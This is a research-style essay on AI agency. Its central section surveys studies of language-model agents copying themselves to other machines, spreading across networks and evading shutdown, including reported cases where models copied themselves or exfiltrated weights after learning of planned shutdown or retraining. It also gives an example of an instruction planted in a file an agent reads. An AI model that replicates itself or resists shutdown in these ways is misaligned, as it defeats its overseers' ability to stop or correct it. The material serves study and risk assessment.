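A system's ability to copy itself also depends heavily on circumstances. If the coding agent in the table loses permission to read its weights, it can no longer copy itself. Under the ability test it then stops being an agent, although its model, harness and plans are unchanged. The same test implies that a horse stops being an agent when it is castrated.

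A test of whether a system can copy itself must specify beforehand what help the system may have. A defender of the requirement could argue that an agent without access still has the ability, because it could copy itself if given access. But with enough help almost any program could do that, because copying a file takes one command. As Hintze notes, no known organism reproduces entirely unaided either. People need a mate and certain nutrients, and viruses need a host's cells.

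Initiative is the most informative of these properties because it reveals something about how the system chooses its actions. But the horizon criterion already covers much of that.

### When a planner would copy itself

Suppose a system has a 20 per cent chance of completing a task. If it makes four copies of itself and all five instances try independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is

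1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 0.67

Suppose success has a utility of 1 and each copy reduces utility by 0.075. The first copy raises the probability of success by 0.16, and each later copy adds less. The fourth adds 0.082, which is still more than 0.075, but a fifth would add only 0.066. A system that maximises expected utility therefore makes exactly four copies. Its expected utility is 0.67 − 0.30 = 0.37, compared with 0.2 if it works alone. If each copy reduced utility by more than 0.16, the system would make none.

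The calculation assumes that the instances fail independently, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of one system usually gave the same result, which suggests that this assumption is often badly wrong. If a system always succeeds at one in five kinds of task and always fails at the rest, running extra copies won't help it succeed at any more of them.

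Copies can also protect against interruption. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that a system with a task has a reason to stay active and acquire resources, even if it has no desire to survive. Suppose a task takes ten days and there is a 10 per cent chance each day that someone switches the machine off for good. One instance has a 35 per cent chance of finishing. With a second instance on a machine that faces the same risk independently, the chance that at least one finishes rises to 58 per cent.

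In cases like these, a system that meets the horizon criterion will copy itself if it has a suitable goal, knows how, has the access it needs and judges the drawbacks small enough. An observer who applies the replication criterion therefore mostly learns what the system has access to.

Some goals give a planner a reason not to copy itself. Suppose its task is to keep a password secret for a month, and each instance that knows the password has a 5 per cent chance of leaking it. The probability that the password stays secret is 95 per cent with one instance, but 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, with five. A good planner would therefore not copy itself, even if copying were free and easy. An observer who required a tendency to copy would conclude that this system was not an agent, even though it avoided copying because it planned ahead.

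Giving a system the same access in both kinds of task and comparing what it does would be a better test than counting copies. A competent planner would copy itself for the difficult task, if copying used few enough resources, but not for the secret one. A worm would copy itself in both, and a chess engine in neither. Copying that changes with the goal is evidence of planning, although the system might have learned the right response as a habit, as with the cleaning robot.

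### Copies make a system harder to stop

Suppose a security team has a 95 per cent chance of finding and stopping each instance of a program, independently of the others. If there are 20 instances, the chance of stopping them all is only 36 per cent, and a single survivor may be able to start copying itself again. The arithmetic is the same for a worm as for a language model that plans years ahead. Planning might make each instance harder to find, but having many copies makes a program harder to stop even if it can't plan.

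People who disagree about the selection argument can therefore agree about this danger. *The Selfish Machine* largely opposes AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's version of the argument, but accepts that superintelligent systems that reproduced and competed without human supervision could be a grave threat. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close such a situation is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) notes that he agrees with them about how serious it would be, and relies on the principle that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying precautions.

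Two proposals for controlling the copying of AI systems don't depend on deciding whether the system is an agent. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want people to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. Rana and Singh (2026) say in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators first need a repeatable way to measure when a system has become evolvable enough to need such controls.

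An inventory of AI systems could record agency and the ability to self-replicate separately. It would list a coding agent with no access to its weights or to other servers as an agent that can't copy itself, and a worm as a non-agent that can. The security team would need to know about both systems, but for different reasons.

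## What counts as an AI system copying itself, and which systems can do it?

Some AI systems can now copy a language model and its harness to another computer and start the copy running, if someone tells them to and the conditions are easy. Whether such a system has copied *itself* depends on which parts count as the system, and other judgments about agency depend on similar choices of boundary. Most of the tests measure ability and provide much less evidence about whether a system would copy itself without being asked.

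### What is the "self" of an AI system?

Suppose a coding agent has worked for a company for a month. Its weights and harness are files that anyone can download. One text file gives its name, its role and its rules, and another holds the notes it has made. One instance is running, with the current task in its context. Someone could copy any of these:

- **The weights.** The copy would have every ability that training gave the model, but it would know nothing about the company. If the weights are the self, the agent existed before the company installed it, and everyone who uses the same model has the same agent.
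- **The instance.** This means copying the weights together with the context and memory. At first the two instances would differ only through random sampling, but they would drift apart as they received different inputs.
- **The harness.** On its own, the copy would be a set of tools with no model to use them.
- **The instructions and notes.** Another model could read these files and carry on under the same name, with the same records but perhaps less skill.

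The online essay *Personality self-replicators* describes systems that copy only their instructions and notes. According to the essay, such a system can rent a model and download most of its harness again, so it needs to copy only "the handful of identity files". One commenter replied that every natural kind of self corresponds to an agent that could try to copy itself, each with its own copying accuracy and way of spreading. Another doubted that the files determine much, since Claude models show a fairly narrow range of characters regardless of their instructions.

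How much the files matter probably varies from case to case. If an agent's instructions tell it to steal money, a successor that keeps those instructions could be dangerous even with a different model. But if the tendency to steal comes from training, new instructions may not remove it. A security team should therefore define the self as whatever has to survive for the harmful behaviour to continue.

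The choice also affects how many agents there are. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal register of AI systems and defines an AI agent to include both a copy that an agent makes of itself and a system of several agents acting together. An agent working with two of its copies could therefore be three entries in the register, or four if the group is also counted.

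### Four acts that people call copying

| Act | What the copy has | What the copy depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Starting another instance through a provider | The same weights, usually with a new context | The provider, and whoever pays for the account |
| Passing on instructions | The same instructions and notes, perhaps with a different model | Any provider that will run a suitable model |
| Moving weights and software to another machine | The same weights and harness | The new machine and whoever controls it |
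| Training an offspring | New weights, which may differ greatly from the parent's | Computing power for the training, then a machine to run on |

Many agents already start other instances. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by the non-profit Palisade Research in which the main agent launched a *sub-agent* to do part of the work, because the whole job would have filled one instance's context. The sub-agent had the same weights and harness, and the main agent passed on instructions to it.

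On a loose reading, any language-model agent with permission to launch sub-agents on the same model would meet the replication criterion.

A strict definition requires the copy to be independent. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) require "a running, separated copy" that has the same functionality and keeps running if the original stops. An agent that uses a closed model such as OpenAI's o1 can copy its harness, but the original and the copy both stop if OpenAI switches off the model. For this reason, the researchers mostly tested open-weight models.

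A copy that can run without the original may still depend on the original's operator. Pan and colleagues ran both the original and the copy on a server they controlled, so they could have stopped both at any time. Under the strictest reading, a copy would have to keep running after its operator had closed every account and switched off every machine they controlled. Researchers can't safely demonstrate that, because they would have to lose control of the copy.

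A system that passes on only its instructions might escape its operator and still depend on a model provider. *Personality self-replicators* predicts that the first such systems will be fairly easy to stop for this reason, because only a few companies offer models that are good enough. A commenter replied that a system could switch providers or fall back on an open-weight model. This objection becomes stronger as open-weight models improve.

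According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic expects that AI systems could soon design and train more capable models without human involvement. Such a model would not count as a copy under Pan and colleagues' definition, which requires the same functionality, but it might be more important than an exact copy.

### Four sets of tests

Pan et al. and Air et al. each tested the whole process of moving a model to another machine. RepliBench (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, splits replication into separate tasks. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a Shanghai AI Laboratory report, Liu, Yu et al. (2026) gave agents a goal that copying themselves could help them reach.

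| Test | What researchers provided | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | A general-purpose harness and a second machine that the system could use | Copy yourself, with no procedure given | 11 of 32 systems succeeded, at rates from 10 to 70 per cent |
| UK AI Security Institute | Separate tasks covering four areas of skill | Complete each task | None of seven models could do every part |
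| Liu and colleagues | A place on a computer cluster, with permission to start services | Keep your service available while an automatic process removes instances | 18 of 21 model variants started extra instances, and 7 set up a separate service, at rates of up to 70 per cent |
| Air and colleagues | A harness, a model's weights and a simple test server with no defences | Gain access to the server and copy the model and harness to it | 0 to 33 per cent for models copying their own weights, and 0 to 81 per cent for closed models copying another model's |

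Pan and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the copied model and its harness were running and answered queries. The success rate generally rose with model size, from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. An online critic of the team's earlier study, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, called the task "rather trivial". The task took about 30 steps, mostly writing code and typing commands, which language models do well. The critic also objected to the small number of trials.

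The later study still gave each system only ten trials. A system that succeeds 10 per cent of the time would fail all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. Some of the 21 systems that never succeeded may therefore have had the ability to copy themselves.

RepliBench tests whether models can obtain computing power and money, get hold of a model's weights, install the model on new machines, and keep it running there. The UK AI Security Institute found that models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies and keep them running. One of the harder tasks was to make a copy that could make further copies across a network. Air and colleagues report that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. A task counts as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeded on 7 per cent of its attempts could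 score about 52 per cent.

Testing the parts separately helps researchers see where models fail, but it can overstate how close the models are to doing the whole job. If a system had a 60 per cent chance of succeeding in each of the four areas, and the chances were independent, it would succeed in all four only 13 per cent of the time. So the institute doesn't claim that a model that can do every part can also combine them.

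Liu and colleagues define self-replication as deploying a complete working replica, including the weights, on other machines. Their results don't match this definition well. One milestone counts any extra instance, even one inside the original service. A stricter milestone requires a separate service that automatic scaling won't shrink. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate on this milestone, 70 per cent, but its weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, so the agent had copied at most the software that called the model.

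The highest success rate Air and colleagues report is 81 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6 in the runs in which it didn't refuse. But Claude was copying the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, so the result doesn't count as self-copying if "self" means the model's own weights. The best result for a model copying its own weights was 33 per cent, for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters.

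The success rate also depends on whether refusals are counted. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs and succeeded in 9 of the other 47, which is 19 per cent of the runs in which it tried and 7 per cent of all runs. The higher rate is a better measure of the model's ability, while the lower one is closer to how often it would succeed if someone gave it the same instructions.

### Copies that make copies

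Air and colleagues tested whether their copies could copy themselves. In one run, a Qwen model started from a single instruction and copied itself through three more machines, until it was running in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. In other tests, the largest Qwen model's success rate fell from 19 per cent for the first copy to 9 and then 6 per cent at the next two stages, which used different test servers.

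A population can grow even with a low success rate. The average number of copies an instance makes is its success rate multiplied by the number of attempts it makes before someone stops it. At a success rate of 33 per cent, the population grows if instances average more than three attempts, and at 6 per cent they need more than about 17. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make.

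These rates would be much lower on the real internet. The researchers told the agents which server to use and left out the defences a company would normally have. Few servers have the hardware to run such a model, and Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle.

Smaller models could run in more places. In work for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) linked 15 television boxes costing about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). The model produced 0.39 tokens, or pieces of text, per second, according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. At that speed, a 1,000-token reply takes about 43 minutes.

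In a separate test, GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, spread a model to all eight devices on a closed network in four of five runs. Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) reports that it reached seven devices in the other run, and that it was spreading a different model with 8 billion parameters. As with Claude and Qwen, this shows that one model can propagate another. Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models kept improving at their past rate, they would match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026.

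Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. Zhou and Freeman themselves treat the results as an upper bound, and Saxton quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

### Reproducing by training an offspring

All these tests involve exact copies of weights, which never vary and so can't evolve. Hintze asked whether a language model could reproduce in a way that allows evolution.

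Hintze's alternative uses a *genome*, a short program that a language model can write out from memory. It works as follows:

1. A model receives a fixed prompt and writes out the genome.
2. A computer runs the genome as a program, which builds a new, untrained language model.
3. The program trains the new model on the text of the genome until it can reproduce it.
4. The new model receives the same prompt and writes out the genome in turn.

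The genome is both a set of instructions for building the offspring and text for the offspring to learn. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed the same double use for self-reproducing machines. A model sometimes makes a mistake as it writes, and the mistake is a mutation.

The first genome was 1,791 bytes long and produced models with about 1.2 million parameters. Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and took 20 offspring genomes from each. The three generations had 14, 15 and 14 exact copies, and every mutation in the other offspring was fatal, because almost any change breaks a program. When he added some text that the program ignored, all 20 offspring in the next generation inherited a misspelling in that text.

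He then showed that selection could improve a poor copier. In a population of 100 models, each had a fixed amount of computing power to use for its own training and for making offspring. At first, 5.5 per cent of an average model's offspring were exact copies. After 16 generations the figure was 92 per cent, mainly because two mutations that happened to make the models train better had spread through the population.

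Many larger models can write such a genome. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, but none of the 18 models that Hintze ran on his own computers did. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the original genome while helping with the research, but its provider's filter blocked the direct request that Hintze sent to every model. The tiny replicators that these models designed contained no knowledge beyond their own genomes.

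To produce an offspring like itself, a large model would also have to pass on what it learned in training. Hintze tried this with one of the smallest ordinary language models, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters that Alibaba had trained on about 36 trillion tokens. After training on 2 billion tokens of text its parent generated, the offspring could reproduce the genome well, but on standard tests it beat random guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. This took about two days on a rented data-centre chip.

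More training would help, but Hintze estimates that training 100 offspring on 10 billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. He also expects each generation to lose knowledge, because models trained on other models' text tend to forget rare things. The smallest model that wrote a working genome was 45 times larger than the one he used as a parent, so models small enough to teach an offspring with little compute are currently too small to design the process.

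A lineage might avoid this problem by copying its weights exactly and changing something else. Hintze suggests, but hasn't tested, that a model could copy its weights and then train the copy a little further on a collection of text that it inherits and alters. Changing the notes that one generation leaves for the next would take even less computing. Wallstreetcn reports that in Zhou and Freeman's experiments, such notes raised the success rate for setting up a model from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent. If the notes are part of the self, copies with identical weights can still inherit differences, and Hintze's argument that exact copies can't evolve doesn't apply to them.

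### Depending on machines that someone else made

Critics object that an AI system can't really replicate itself because it relies on hardware and software that it didn't make. Hintze replies that no organism reproduces entirely unaided either. The same reply applies to von Neumann's imaginary machines, which relied on the rules of the grid they occupied. In Hintze's own experiments, a computer runs each genome and prompts each model, and he compares this support to the physics and chemistry that a cell relies on. The computer treats every genome in the same way and doesn't determine what an offspring will be.

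Hintze's criterion is whether the system's own activity produces the copy. Engineers often improve bus timetables by simulated evolution, but a separate program does all the copying and altering, so the timetable doesn't replicate itself. By this standard, a language model that transfers its own weights replicates itself, even though it needs a working computer to receive them.

A far more demanding standard requires a *self-sufficient* AI population, one that could continue indefinitely without human help. It would have to generate electricity, repair its computers and eventually make new chips and the machines that produce them. The tests covered none of this, and every copy ran on hardware that people had built and were powering.

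Each standard suits a different question. Anyone asking whether AI systems could outlast humanity needs the self-sufficiency standard. That standard is much too high for a security team, because a population of AI systems that depends on people can still be very hard to remove, just as people have eradicated very few viruses even though viruses depend entirely on their hosts. Cutting off the electricity would stop an AI system that had spread to millions of household devices, but it would also stop hospitals and water pumps.

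### Would a system copy itself without being asked?

Air and colleagues say they measured capability, not *propensity* (whether a system would try to replicate). Their agents copied models because they were instructed to, as were the agents in Pan and colleagues' main experiment.

Liu and colleagues' test comes closer to measuring initiative, because the instructions never mentioned copying. But the agent was told to watch the number of running instances and to act if it fell, and starting more instances is the obvious response. Liu and colleagues describe the agents as recognising threats to their own existence, but a simpler explanation is that the agents were doing their job of keeping a service available.

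The agents' mistakes also suggest that many of them weren't planning well. One Qwen model kept raising the number of instances to nine while the automatic process kept reducing it, and never tried a separate service. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a working separate service, saw that the original was still shrinking, and created a second one that it didn't need.

In some experiments, AI systems have copied themselves, or tried to, without being asked. Pan and colleagues report cases in which a system learned during an unrelated task that people intended to shut it down, then copied itself to another machine. Air and colleagues cite work by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) on Claude 3 Opus. After training on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests, the model tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent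 in a control condition. Researchers had designed these situations to give the system a reason to copy itself, so the rates don't indicate how often systems would do so in ordinary use.

The UK AI Security Institute looked for spontaneous attempts at self-replication and, according to Air and colleagues, had found none by December 2025, even though the success rate on its replication tests had risen from 5 to 60 per cent over the previous two years. This is reassuring, but tests can't rule out rare behaviour. If a system makes no attempt in 300 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), which would mean 10,000 attempts across a million similar tasks.

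## What do the three criteria leave out?

The three-part definition doesn't specify why a system acts or whose goal it pursues, and it treats agency as either present or absent. Other accounts require beliefs and desires, a history of learning, or the ability to judge when to act. The most demanding requirement is that an agent own its reasons. Researchers can test parts of these requirements, but nobody has a reliable test for whether an agent owns its reasons.

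### Beliefs and desires that cause action

Philosophers have traditionally held that an agent acts because of what it believes and wants. For example, someone opens a fridge because they are hungry and think there is food inside. The horizon criterion requires that a system's choices maximise expected utility, but not that beliefs or desires cause them.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, makes agency of this kind the first of three conditions for free will. For him, a belief represents how the world is, and a desire represents either a situation to bring about or a ranking of possible situations. A system with free will must also have alternatives to choose from, and its mental states must cause its actions. For List, a mental state causes an action if two things are true:

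1. Without that state, the system would not have acted.
2. With that state, it would also act in other, similar circumstances.

If List intends to vote yes in a committee, he raises his arm, and without the intention he would keep it down. His brain carries out the intention through some exact pattern of firing neurons, but that pattern is too detailed to explain the vote well.

Researchers can test both statements on a neural network if they can find the representation they want to alter. In Anthropic's experiment with the rhyming couplet, for example, the model ended the line with a different word when researchers suppressed its representation of "rabbit".

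A thermostat also passes, because it turns the heater on only when its sensor registers cold. List would also ask whether attributing beliefs and goals to the system explains it better than describing its mechanism does, and for a thermostat it doesn't. He treats the success of such an explanation as evidence that a system is an agent, just as the success of theories of gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

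Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* uses a stricter account of belief. To count as a belief, a system's information must have some internal structure, change with new evidence, and combine with other information and with different goals. A thermostat's reading leads to only one action, so it isn't a belief. By contrast, a coding agent that learns the payroll server restarts at midnight should avoid that time when asked to schedule a long backup, but choose it when asked to install an update that needs a restart. An observer can run this test today without seeing inside the model.

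*AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that almost all the theories it considers allow language-model agents to have beliefs and desires. One of the less demanding is the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's, on which to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. He defines belief in terms of desire in much the same way, so an observer who knows neither an agent's beliefs nor its desires faces the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, warn against assuming that language-model agents have coherent goals, because these agents inherit the unpredictability of the models they are built on.

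Some agents keep their goals in a text file, but reading the file may not reveal the goals they act on. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* argues that this design makes an agent's behaviour predictable from its beliefs and desires. A critic replied that a program could store the opposite of each task it receives and reverse the task again when it reads it back. Anyone reading the file would then mistake the agent's goal for its opposite. Editing the file and watching what the agent did next would reveal the reversal.

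### Separating goals from habits

A system can behave as if it wants something because it has learned which actions usually work. Dung distinguishes this *habitual* control from *goal-directed* control, in which the system represents an outcome's value and how its actions lead to that outcome, and uses both to choose what to do.

Psychologists use *outcome devaluation* to distinguish goal-directed behavior from habit in animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then takes the lever away and makes the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it no longer delivers any food. A rat acting out of habit keeps pressing as before. A rat that presses less from the start must be using what it knows about the food's value, because it has had no chance to learn that pressing is no longer worthwhile.

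The same design would work for many AI systems. A game-playing agent could learn to collect coins, then learn separately that coins have become worthless. Its first few moves afterwards would show whether it had been acting from habit. This test would be a useful addition to the horizon criterion, but the result might be hard to interpret for a language model, which may just follow the latest statement about what coins are worth.

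*Active Inference*, the 2026 proposal for a definition that is neither too simple nor too human-like, goes further and tries to put a number on agency. *Active Inference* requires actions to be intentional, rational and explainable by the system's internal states. Its measure is *empowerment*, the amount of information that a system's choice of action carries about what it expects to observe next. If a mouse can go left or right and expects always to end up where it chose, its empowerment is 1 bit. If it expects to slip to the opposite side 25 per cent of the time, the figure is

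1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.19 bits

The figure is zero for a system that expects to land at random. The worked example in *Active Inference* is a simulated maze with two steps and three actions, and the researchers know every belief and preference because they wrote them. For a large language model, someone would first have to find its beliefs and preferences. Empowerment also depends heavily on the surroundings. A mouse that moves from carpet to ice and learns how slippery the ice is loses four-fifths of its empowerment, but it seems wrong to say that the mouse has become much less of an agent.

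### A history of learning

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that a system's past determines whether it has goals. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of action. A bird that eats red pellets and finds them tasty learns to peck at them. The state of its visual system that indicates red pellets now causes the pecking, and it does so because it indicates red pellets. For Dretske, this makes the pecking an action.

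Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also fits this account. Training gave it internal patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas and cause it to output "panda". But it pursues no goal, because its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, and its training compares each answer only with the correct label. Butlin therefore adds that the learning process must respond to how present outputs affect later inputs, and must work to improve performance over a series of inputs.

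Q-learning, which DeepMind used to train a network on Atari games, meets this condition. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow action a in state s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it has just received, γ is the discount factor and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the next state. Suppose that pressing a button earns nothing but opens a door, and the system has already learned that going through the door is worth 10 points. If γ is 0.9 and its estimate for the button is 0, the expression equals 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate for the button rises, and the system comes to press it because of what the press makes possible.

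Butlin's verdicts differ from those of the three-part definition. A chess engine that plans with rules its programmers supplied can look twenty moves ahead, but Butlin doesn't count it as an agent because it hasn't learned. The Atari network is an agent even after training stops, whereas *Discovering Agents* generally excludes frozen policies. A language model trained only to predict text isn't an agent, because its outputs during training never affect its later inputs. Further training by reinforcement learning on long series of commands would seem to make it one.

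A developer can already apply Butlin's test by checking the training records, but an outside observer can't apply it by watching what a system does. Someone could use ordinary labelled examples to train a second network to copy every move the Atari network makes, and Butlin says the copy would not be an agent. His reason is that a history of learning sets a standard of success for a system, much as natural selection makes pumping blood the function of a heart. But if both networks ended up with the same weights, they would behave identically from then on. Their different histories might matter to a philosopher asking what each is supposed to achieve, but wouldn't help anyone predict what either will do.

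### Can a system own a goal that someone gave it?

Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people still set most AI systems' final goals. A passenger tells a driverless car where to go, and the car works out the route. *Human Goals Are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) treats this dependence on human goals as essential to AI agency. On this view, people are responsible for the failures of medical software because its designers set both its goal and its intended use.

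Where a goal came from is a poor test of whose goal it is. Evolution gave people hunger, and employers give them tasks that they come to care about. List makes a similar point about free will, which nobody would have if it required control over everything that shaped their character. Chai and Railton note that people and other natural agents can also revise their final goals. A bacterium probably can't, but many biologists would still call it an agent.

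The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes the objective a system was selected to achieve from any goals the system itself has. Evolution gave insects the instincts to keep a complex colony going, but no insect needs to have the colony's success as its goal. Similarly, training can make a system good at earning a reward without making the reward its goal.

A practical test for a goal that comes from a user is whether it keeps guiding the system's behaviour when other influences compete with it. Someone could ask a coding agent to reduce a company's hosting bill, then add the sentence "Delete the backups" to a file the agent reads. If the agent deletes them, it has no stable goal of its own, since it follows whatever instruction it read last, but if it ignores the sentence and keeps cutting the bill, it has taken on the user's goal in a sense that matters for predicting its behaviour.

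Dung describes a more demanding kind of ownership. To act for reasons in the full sense, a system might have to recognise its reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and approve or reject them. He suggests looking for this ability by using tests of reflection developed for animals, examining the system's explicit reasoning, and tracking its internal representations. Language models are hard to test for this ability because they have learned from a vast amount of human self-examination and can write a convincing account of their reasons whether or not those reasons affected the choice. Dung also leaves open whether a system could own its reasons without being able to reflect on them.

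*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* largely avoids the problem by classifying an agent by whether it has a *mandate*, a revocable authorisation to act on someone's behalf. A coding agent working for a developer has one, and a system that learns a game by playing against itself doesn't. An auditor can check for a mandate using contracts and access permissions, but the mandate shows who answers for the system rather than what the system is trying to do.

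### Knowing when to act

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* also adds a requirement about judgement. Its five elements are perception, standing intent, an appraisal of what matters, constraints and feedback. Standing intent is a commitment that lasts even when nothing is happening. Appraisal means weighing the present situation against those commitments. Most current systems wait for a request, but a person's assistant also has to decide whether anything needs doing.

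Suppose a personal assistant program receives three messages within a few minutes. A critical system at work has failed, the user hasn't moved for hours, and other parents are discussing a school event. The program should probably report the failure immediately, mention the lack of movement at the next pause and summarise the school messages later. If one of the school messages were about the user's child being taken to hospital, the order should change. A program could detect and understand all three messages and still interrupt at the wrong time.

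None of the three criteria covers this judgement directly. A perfect maximiser of the right utility function would get the order right, but the whole difficulty would then lie in writing that function. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* proposes a classification method and some benchmark scenarios but reports no results. Testers could already run scenarios like the one with the three messages and compare a program's choices with those of people who know the user, but they could not expect a single correct answer, because reasonable people would disagree about when to interrupt.

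Dung has a simpler requirement of the same kind. He says a system has minimal autonomy if it can start acting without a prompt, which ChatGPT could not do when he wrote. The requirement is easy to check, but a timer that called the model every minute would be enough to satisfy it.

### Ngo's six factors

Ngo wanted a definition based on how a system thinks, because practically any behaviour maximises some utility function. He proposed six factors, each a matter of degree, and called them a starting point. He didn't propose tests for them, but some could be based on existing methods.

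| Factor | What a system with a lot of it does | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | Ask it to predict the results of its own actions, then let it act |
| Planning | Considers many courses of action, including long ones | Look for future steps in its activations and alter them |
| Consequentialism | Chooses a plan for the value of its outcomes | Devalue the outcome |
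| Scale | Takes account of effects that are far away or long delayed | None that is practical, because tests are small and short |
| Coherence | Directs all its parts towards the plan it judges best | Check whether its parts, or repeated runs, work against each other |
| Flexibility | Changes its plan when circumstances change | Block the usual route to the goal |

Of Ngo's six properties, planning, consequentialism and scale overlap with the horizon criterion, and flexibility overlaps with the causal test in *Discovering Agents*. Self-awareness and coherence are the clearest additions. The list does not include self-replication. Ngo thinks that a calculator probably has none of the six, and that a navigation app has a little consequentialism because it sends drivers around traffic. He also thought that systems might eventually answer questions no human could while having none of these properties,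 because he saw agency as something that training has to select for rather than a by-product of intelligence.

### How a system processes information

Behaviour can be a misleading sign of agency. The best poker player at a table may lose because of bad cards, and a simple device may look purposeful. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* therefore sorts systems by how they turn inputs into outputs.

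- **Class I:** R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t). The system only scales its input by some factor α(t), which doesn't depend on the input, so an observer who knew α(t) could work backwards from output to input, apart from the noise.
- **Class II:** R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t). The system transforms its input in a way that nobody can fully reverse, and it may use memory, but the rule T never changes.
- **Class III:** The rule itself changes as a result of the system's own activity.

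Only Class III systems can be agents, though some may not be. The researchers illustrate the classes with simulations of simple devices and compare how much memory and adaptivity each shows, so the method can already be applied to systems of that size.

The paper's classes are harder to apply consistently. The paper puts the classical on/off thermostat in Class I but the "bang-bang" thermostat, an engineering term for much the same device, in Class II. Neither belongs in Class I by the paper's definition, because an "on" signal doesn't show whether the room is at 12 degrees or 19.

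Whether a rule has changed depends on what counts as the rule, which is a deeper problem for both the boundary between the upper two classes and the causal test. The researchers reject the view that agency depends on a frame of reference, because agency would then not be an objective feature of a system. But their own test cannot classify a language model in a harness until someone decides whether the model's growing context is part of the rule.

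### Agency as a matter of degree

Some researchers decline to draw a line at all. Alan Chan and colleagues, in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
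- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach into the future.

Chan and colleagues compare two ways of compiling a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, chooses the papers and writes the text, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. They call many factory robots autonomous but not agents, because the robots work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making.

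Anyone compiling a list of agents still needs a threshold for inclusion. The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey et al., 2025) adopted these four characteristics and documented 67 systems as of the end of 2024. It included only systems with meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, which could hold open-ended conversations and search the web. That comparison made sense at the time, but a threshold tied to one product soon becomes outdated, and two annotators could reasonably disagree about what counts as "meaningfully" more. The later edition's cut-off of three tool calls is cruder but easier to check.

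*Defining AI Agents*, the 2026 compendium by Mia Lassiter and Brinnae Bent, organises existing tests under five dimensions. *Defining AI Agents* covers interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and *temporal coherence*, which means staying consistent in memory, context and intent. Each dimension has components with their own metrics. For navigation, a common score is

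SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

where N is the number of runs, Sᵢ is 1 if run i reaches the target and 0 if it doesn't, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path and pᵢ is the length of the path taken. A robot that walks 20 metres to a target 10 metres away scores 0.5 for that run. For tools, one index gives 1 point for the best use of a tool, takes off 1 for misuse and half a point for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent with six best uses, two misuses and two missed opportunities scores (6 − 2 − 1) / 10, or 0.3.

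Gathering these tests in one place makes systems easier to compare and would help settle disputes in which each side is measuring something different. But most of the metrics measure skill rather than agency. A robot programmed with the shortest route would get a perfect navigation score, even though Butlin would not count it as an agent.

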